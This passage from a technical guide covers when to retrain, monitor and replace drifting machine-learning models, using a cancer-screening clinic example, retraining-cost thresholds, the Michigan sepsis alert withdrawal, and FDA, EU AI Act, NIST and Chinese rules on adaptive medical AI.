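| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error threshold used 66% to 77% of its retraining budget on chance fluctuations before the shift. ADWIN used too little of its budget when the shift was gradual, only 30%. The schedule always left some retrainings for later. The schedule's disadvantage under recurring shifts could be due to chance.

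A fixed retraining schedule can't be kept if each new model takes longer to be ready than the interval between retrainings. In one case, retraining was planned every 500 steps, but each new model took 520 steps to be ready, so every second retraining had to be skipped.

When Dasari's model also learned from each new label, no retraining policy differed meaningfully from never retraining. This result does not carry over to test-time adaptation, which has no labels to learn from. The model was also simple and linear, and its labels arrived immediately.

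Other studies favour more flexible timing. In the simulations of *AMUSE* (2024), learned update times did better than about the same number of evenly spaced updates. *RCCDA* (2025) keeps updates within a fixed resource budget instead of assigning a cost to each retraining. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (Valli V and Ji, 2026) reports that a learned policy outperformed schedules at predicting flight delays, but its F1 score was only 0.21, below the roughly 0.30 it would have scored by calling every flight late. The paper's more useful finding is that the policy made 169 updates when rewarded for accuracy and only 8 when rewarded for F1, so the choice of loss can matter more than the choice of policy.

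### Weighing the probability of a shift

An operator is often unsure whether a shift is real or lasting. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, proposes retraining when

$$P(\text{shift}) > \frac{\text{churn cost}}{\text{bias cost}}.$$

The churn cost is the cost of retraining needlessly, including computing, staff time and the risk of new faults. The bias cost is the loss from keeping an out-of-date model when the shift is real. If retraining costs the same whether or not the shift is real, and removes the whole loss, it is worthwhile when the bias cost multiplied by the probability of a shift exceeds the churn cost.

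If the message company's shift is real, waiting 90 days would cost it $33,750, so it should retrain only if the probability that the shift is real is above 89%. The planning period matters as much as the evidence, because over 180 days waiting would cost $108,000 and the threshold would fall to 28%.

The probability that an alarm reflects a harmful shift depends on how often such shifts occur and on the monitor's detection and false alarm rates. Suppose a harmful shift occurs in 10% of months, and the monitor detects 60% of these shifts and raises a false alarm in 5% of other months. After an alarm, the probability of a harmful shift is $0.06/(0.06+0.045)$, or 57%. That would justify retraining over a 180-day horizon but not over a 90-day one.

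*Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (Katz, 2026) expresses the threshold as the churn cost divided by the sum of the churn cost and the cost of waiting. This agrees with the earlier version only if the cost of waiting is net of the cost of retraining. Over 90 days, that net cost is $3,750, and the threshold is again 89%. Using the full $33,750 would lower the threshold to 47% and lead to retraining too readily.

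Treating a shift as either present or absent also ignores its size. The follow-up paper therefore proposes retraining when the expected loss over the next period exceeds the cost of retraining. If the message company made this decision daily, it would never retrain, because even a model that misrouted every message would lose only $5,000 a day. Katz acknowledges that a full solution would account for later periods.

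The paper's simulation supports using evidence and costs together, but gives less support to the one-period rule. In 72 scenarios with shifts, a frozen statistical model ran beside a copy that kept learning from labelled data. One policy retrained when the gap between the two passed a threshold tuned to the total cost. This policy had a lower total cost than a tuned schedule in all 72 scenarios, by 32% on average. It also did better than CUSUM, a detector that adds up recent losses, in 58 scenarios, but by only 2.5% on average. The policy that applied the one-period rule directly had a lower total cost than the schedule in 67 scenarios, but a lower total cost than CUSUM in only 6.

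Schedules did much worse here than in Dasari's experiments, probably because the two studies set up the comparison differently. Katz counted a cost for every retraining and tuned the triggers to minimize the total cost. Dasari tuned them mainly to detect a sudden shift and gave each policy a fixed budget, which only the schedule spread evenly over time. An operator who adopts a detector should therefore include the real cost of retraining when tuning it on past data.

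### When a safety limit comes first

Some mistakes should not be weighed against the cost of retraining. The screening clinic sees about 104 cancers a year, so if the model's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, it would miss about ten more a year. If retraining cost $300,000 and the clinic planned one year ahead, a clinic deciding on cost alone would keep the old model unless it valued avoiding each missed cancer at more than about $29,000. At a clinic a tenth of the size, the figure would be $290,000, so women there would get a worse model only because there are fewer of them.

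Teams should therefore rule out options that exceed the failure limit before comparing costs. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends stop thresholds at which a system can be suspended when safety is threatened, and treats retraining as an option only after the cause has been investigated.

A limit also changes the cost calculation. If the message company had set its limit at 15%, the adapted model would reach it after 40 days, long before reaching the 19% at which retraining was cheapest. Training and validation take 30 days, so the company would have to start by day 10. If it missed that date and staff had to route every message at $0.30 each, routing would cost $3,000 a day, compared with $400 a day for the new model's errors. Retraining would then pay for itself in about 12 days.

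### What only labels can show

The company can get the number of predictions from its logs, the price of an error from its accounts and the cost of computing from a supplier. Four other inputs require correct answers:

- the adapted model's current error rate
- the speed at which that rate is rising
- the error rate of a retrained model on recent cases that it was not trained on
- the speed at which the retrained model will age, which the company can estimate by replaying earlier versions on later labelled data.

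Label-free estimates of performance can fail once a model adapts, and they cannot be made for a retrained model before it exists. Katz suggests first training a small model on recent labelled data, which uses less compute than full retraining and gives a preview of its results. If the small model does as badly as the current one, the problem may lie in the inputs or labels, and full retraining may not help.

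The rise in the error rate is especially hard to measure. If the company labels 1,000 random messages now and another 1,000 in 30 days, and the error rate goes from 11% to 14%, the 95% interval for the rise runs from almost zero to 0.2 points a day. Even if the company knew the three-point gap at the start exactly, retraining could take anywhere from two to six months to pay for itself.

Labeling data for the new model adds to the cost of retraining, and the number of labels needed is uncertain. Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *How Many Labels Are Enough?*, predict this number by fitting a learning curve to a pilot that uses 15% to 30% of the planned labels. They estimated that a classifier would need between 435 and 2,418 labels to reach 85% accuracy on fetal ultrasound images, depending on how the team chose which images to label. Their system first rules out any approach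 whose predicted best accuracy is below the clinical minimum. These predictions can be wrong. For one approach to classifying skin lesions, the predicted maximum was 54.7%, but the model reached 68.7% with all the labels.

With few recent labels, a smaller update may be better than full retraining. Ma, Jia and Zhang found in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* that when the error was mostly a uniform shift in predicted risk, correcting that shift was more reliable than refitting the whole model.

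## Retiring the old model and bringing in its replacement

A new model takes weeks or months to build. Until it is ready, two human readers or an earlier version that is within the failure limit should make the decisions. The old model can keep scoring images silently so the clinic can later compare its predictions with the replacement's.

### Keeping a record of a model that changed

One saved file is enough to reproduce every prediction of a fixed model. A model that updates after every 64 images goes through about 16 versions a week, or 800 a year. The clinic can trace a result only if it stored the version number, score and threshold with each image. Full copies of every version may take too much space, but with Tent the clinic could save only the adjusted parameters and a list of the images in each batch.

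The clinic can use these records to work out when the decline began, then ask radiologists to reread the images that the model cleared after that date. The US Food and Drug Administration raises a related question in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), guidance for makers of AI-enabled medical devices. The agency asks whether manufacturers will rerun old patient data on an updated model and whether they plan to communicate clinically meaningful differences.

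### Finding the cause and collecting labels

New training data can contain the same fault that broke the old model. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a routine update to a hospital's record system that changes how the system defines a variable. The hospital may need to correct the link between that variable and the model, retrain, or do both. If it retrained without looking for the cause, the new model would learn from the wrong values and could fail when someone corrected them.

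The clinic then needs labelled images from scanner B that represent all the women it screens, including those the old model cleared. Missed cancers can take three years to appear, so the quickest source of these images may be other clinics that installed the same scanner earlier. The clinic should set aside a test set before training begins and put all of a woman's images in either the training set or the test set. The FDA recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the training data.

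### Errors that a replacement can inherit

Labelling new images with the old model's predictions is cheap, but the replacement then learns the old mistakes as correct answers. If the test labels come from the same model, the test will not reveal the problem. Suppose the replacement is wrong on 10% of cases and the test labels are wrong on 5%, with two possible answers per case. If the two sets of mistakes are independent, the measured error rate is

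$$0.10\times0.95+0.05\times0.90=14\%.$$

If the replacement has learned to repeat every mistake in the labels, those mistakes don't count as errors, and its measured error rate is only 5%. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers whether errors in the reference labels correlate with the device's errors.

Training on biopsy results can also pass on the old model's mistakes, because its recalls influenced who had a biopsy. In the earlier example, prompt follow-up found only eight of twelve cancers, so a model trained on the early results would learn to treat the other four as healthy tissue.

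Starting from the adapted parameters carries a different risk. In a simple case, training minimises a squared error, and adaptation has moved one parameter a distance $d$ from its best value. After $n$ training steps, the remaining distance is

$$d\,(1-\eta c)^n,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c$ measures how strongly the labelled data constrain that parameter. With $\eta c=0.01$, 13% of the distance remains after 200 steps. If the parameter matters for only one case in a hundred, $\eta c$ might be 0.0001, and 98% remains. Retraining could therefore repair the common cases while leaving damage that affects rare cancers, or the effects of a poisoned image.

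Adapted parameters may still be a good starting point because they are already adjusted to scanner B. The clinic can train one candidate from the source model and another from the latest validated adapted version, using the same labels. If neither is clearly better, the one trained from the source model is the safer choice because its history is known.

### Comparing three models

The FDA recommends comparing a modified device with both the original version and the last modified one. For the clinic, those versions are the frozen source model and the adapted model. Both comparisons are needed because a candidate could beat the source model but be worse than the adapted model it would replace, or beat a badly damaged adapted model but be worse than the source model.

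The comparison should use the predictions the adapted model made while it was in use. Running it on a test set with many added cancers would make it adapt to that set, so the comparison would be with a different model.

A non-inferiority test checks that a candidate model is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Suppose the test set contains 200 cancers, and the candidate catches 12 that the adapted model missed but misses 8 that the adapted model caught. The candidate's sensitivity is two percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of roughly −2.4 to 6.4 points. It would pass with a margin of three points and fail with a margin of two, so the clinic must choose the margin before it sees the results. Radiologists should also check whether the eight cancers that only the adapted model caught have something in common.

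If a candidate fails and the team cannot resolve the failure, the FDA expects the manufacturer to record it and not release the change.

### Running in parallel, switching over and keeping a way back

Next, the candidate scores new images without influencing anyone's decisions. In eight weeks, the clinic would screen 2,000 women, about 16 of whom would have cancers that screening detects. That is enough to estimate a 5% recall rate to within about one percentage point, but sensitivity only to within about 15 points. The parallel run can reveal missing images, software faults and more recalls than the clinic can manage, but evidence about missed cancers has to come from the labelled test set.

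The clinic can then switch over one scanner or one day of the week at a time. Before it starts, it should write down what would make it switch back and what it would switch back to. If the old model exceeded the failure limit, the clinic should switch back to the human readers who took over from that model. The new model also needs its own thresholds and alarm settings, because the old ones were based on a different model's outputs. Adaptation should stay off until the clinic has tested it on the new model, as it did with the old model before the first deployment.

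Once the replacement has passed its first checks with complete labels, the clinic can retire the old model. It should keep the old model's parameters and logs, since it may need to review a past prediction if a cancer is found two years later.

### Models that hospitals stopped or replaced

In the best-documented withdrawal, the University of Michigan switched off an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in April 2020. The alert used a model from Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems. According to Finlayson and colleagues, COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the hospital's AI governance committee decided to stop using the model.

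Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) report in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that the University of Michigan paused the alerts between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses complained that there were too many. They also counted alerts at 24 hospitals, including Michigan's, and aligned the counts by the date of each hospital's first case.

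| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

A monitor that counted only alerts would have shown no change after one week, because the number of patients in the hospitals was falling while the share with an alert rose.

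These figures do not show that the model had become less accurate. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they note that cancelled operations had left the hospitals with sicker patients, which could explain the higher share. The alerts might have been as accurate as before but too many for the staff. Pausing them was reasonable whether or not accuracy had fallen. The two accounts share an author, so they are not fully independent.

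Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. The probability that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, but it still produced many alerts, many of them false. The study recommends that each hospital validate the new version on its own patients.

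*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026) describes how the manufacturer of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, updated its model under a plan the FDA had already authorised. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original and be non-inferior to it in subgroups. No patient could appear in both the training and test data. The update was a scheduled improvement to a fixed model, so it offers no evidence about how quickly anyone would notice a failure.

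None of these accounts describes a model that adapted at test time. *AEGIS* (2026), a proposal for monitoring medical AI, notes that marketed AI devices are generally locked after authorisation, so medicine offers few chances to observe such a case. In late 2024, an FDA official said that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI-enabled device, Healthcare Dive reported. Public records also cover sudden failures better than gradual declines. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA's adverse-event database cannot capture a gradual decline because it is not a reportable event.

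### Change-control plans in the United States

A manufacturer normally needs new FDA authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets it get permission in advance. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer must follow its plan once FDA has authorised it. The 2024 version states that departing from an authorised plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which means the manufacturer may not sell it across state lines.

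The FDA says in the 2024 version that it will consider plans for automatic updates, including updates that differ between hospitals. It suggests manufacturers set limits on what those updates may change. It also asks how often updates will occur, how the manufacturer will monitor performance, and whether there are criteria for returning to an earlier version.

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

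### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements, and must pass another after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning, however, changes to the algorithm and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and they were part of the original assessment, according to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page.

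The Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

Other articles in the Act, as adopted in 2024, deal with failure. Article 72 requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. Under Article 20, a provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall its system if it has reason to think the system no longer complies. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses the system, such as a clinic, to inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions.

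These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. The later date would apply to the screening classifier if it is high-risk as a medical device. The amendment also lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already gives equal protection.

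### Deciding who can switch a model off

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Its *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls for procedures to decommission AI systems safely and for people assigned to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance is inconsistent with their intended use. For the clinic, this means naming someone who can stop the classifier without calling a meeting, and a deputy for when that person is away. Michigan already had a committee with this authority, which may be why it could act on the nurses' complaints within weeks.

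According to *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a summary by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, NIST's companion playbook advises planning resources for certain kinds of system, including those that update themselves and those trained without access to correct answers. Test-time adaptation fits both descriptions. NIST is revising the framework.

### Rules for a model that changes every day

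A manufacturer cannot seek authorisation for each of 16 updates a week, so it would have to get the update rule and its limits approved in advance. But a test-time update affects the next patients before anyone has checked it against labels, and the FDA expects a modification to meet preset criteria before release.

A very small adaptation might satisfy both. Suppose the software can change only one number, which it adds to every score and keeps between −0.5 and 0.5. Sensitivity is lowest at −0.5, and needless recalls are most common at 0.5. The manufacturer can test those two settings on labelled cases. As long as future images resemble the test images, every setting in between will have at least the sensitivity measured at −0.5 and no more needless recalls than were measured at 0.5. Tent changes thousands of scales and shifts, and no practical number of tests could cover all their combinations.

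For larger adaptations, the manufacturer could let a copy of the model adapt in the background and release a fixed snapshot once a month if it passes a labelled test. Patients would always get a tested version, but the deployed model would no longer adapt to a new scanner within days. The manufacturer would also need fresh test cases, because repeatedly choosing snapshots on the same cases makes the results look too good.

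The European exception covers changes in performance that the provider determined in advance. A provider can specify the update rule beforehand, but cannot know how that rule will change accuracy on unlabelled images from a scanner that does not exist yet. It is unclear whether a rule with tested limits is enough to qualify for the exception.

A clinic that adds Tent to a purchased classifier is in a weaker position than the manufacturer, because the original assessment probably did not cover that change. If the change counts as a substantial modification, Article 25 of the Act makes the clinic the provider, with all the provider's duties. The clinic should therefore get the manufacturer's written agreement before turning on adaptation.

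China is stricter. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* reports that the Chinese regulator does not allow medical devices to keep learning in use and requires identical inputs to produce identical results. A method that carries updates from one patient to the next cannot meet the second rule. A method that restores the source model before every image could meet it if it used no random steps, though the regulator might still treat the method as adaptive.
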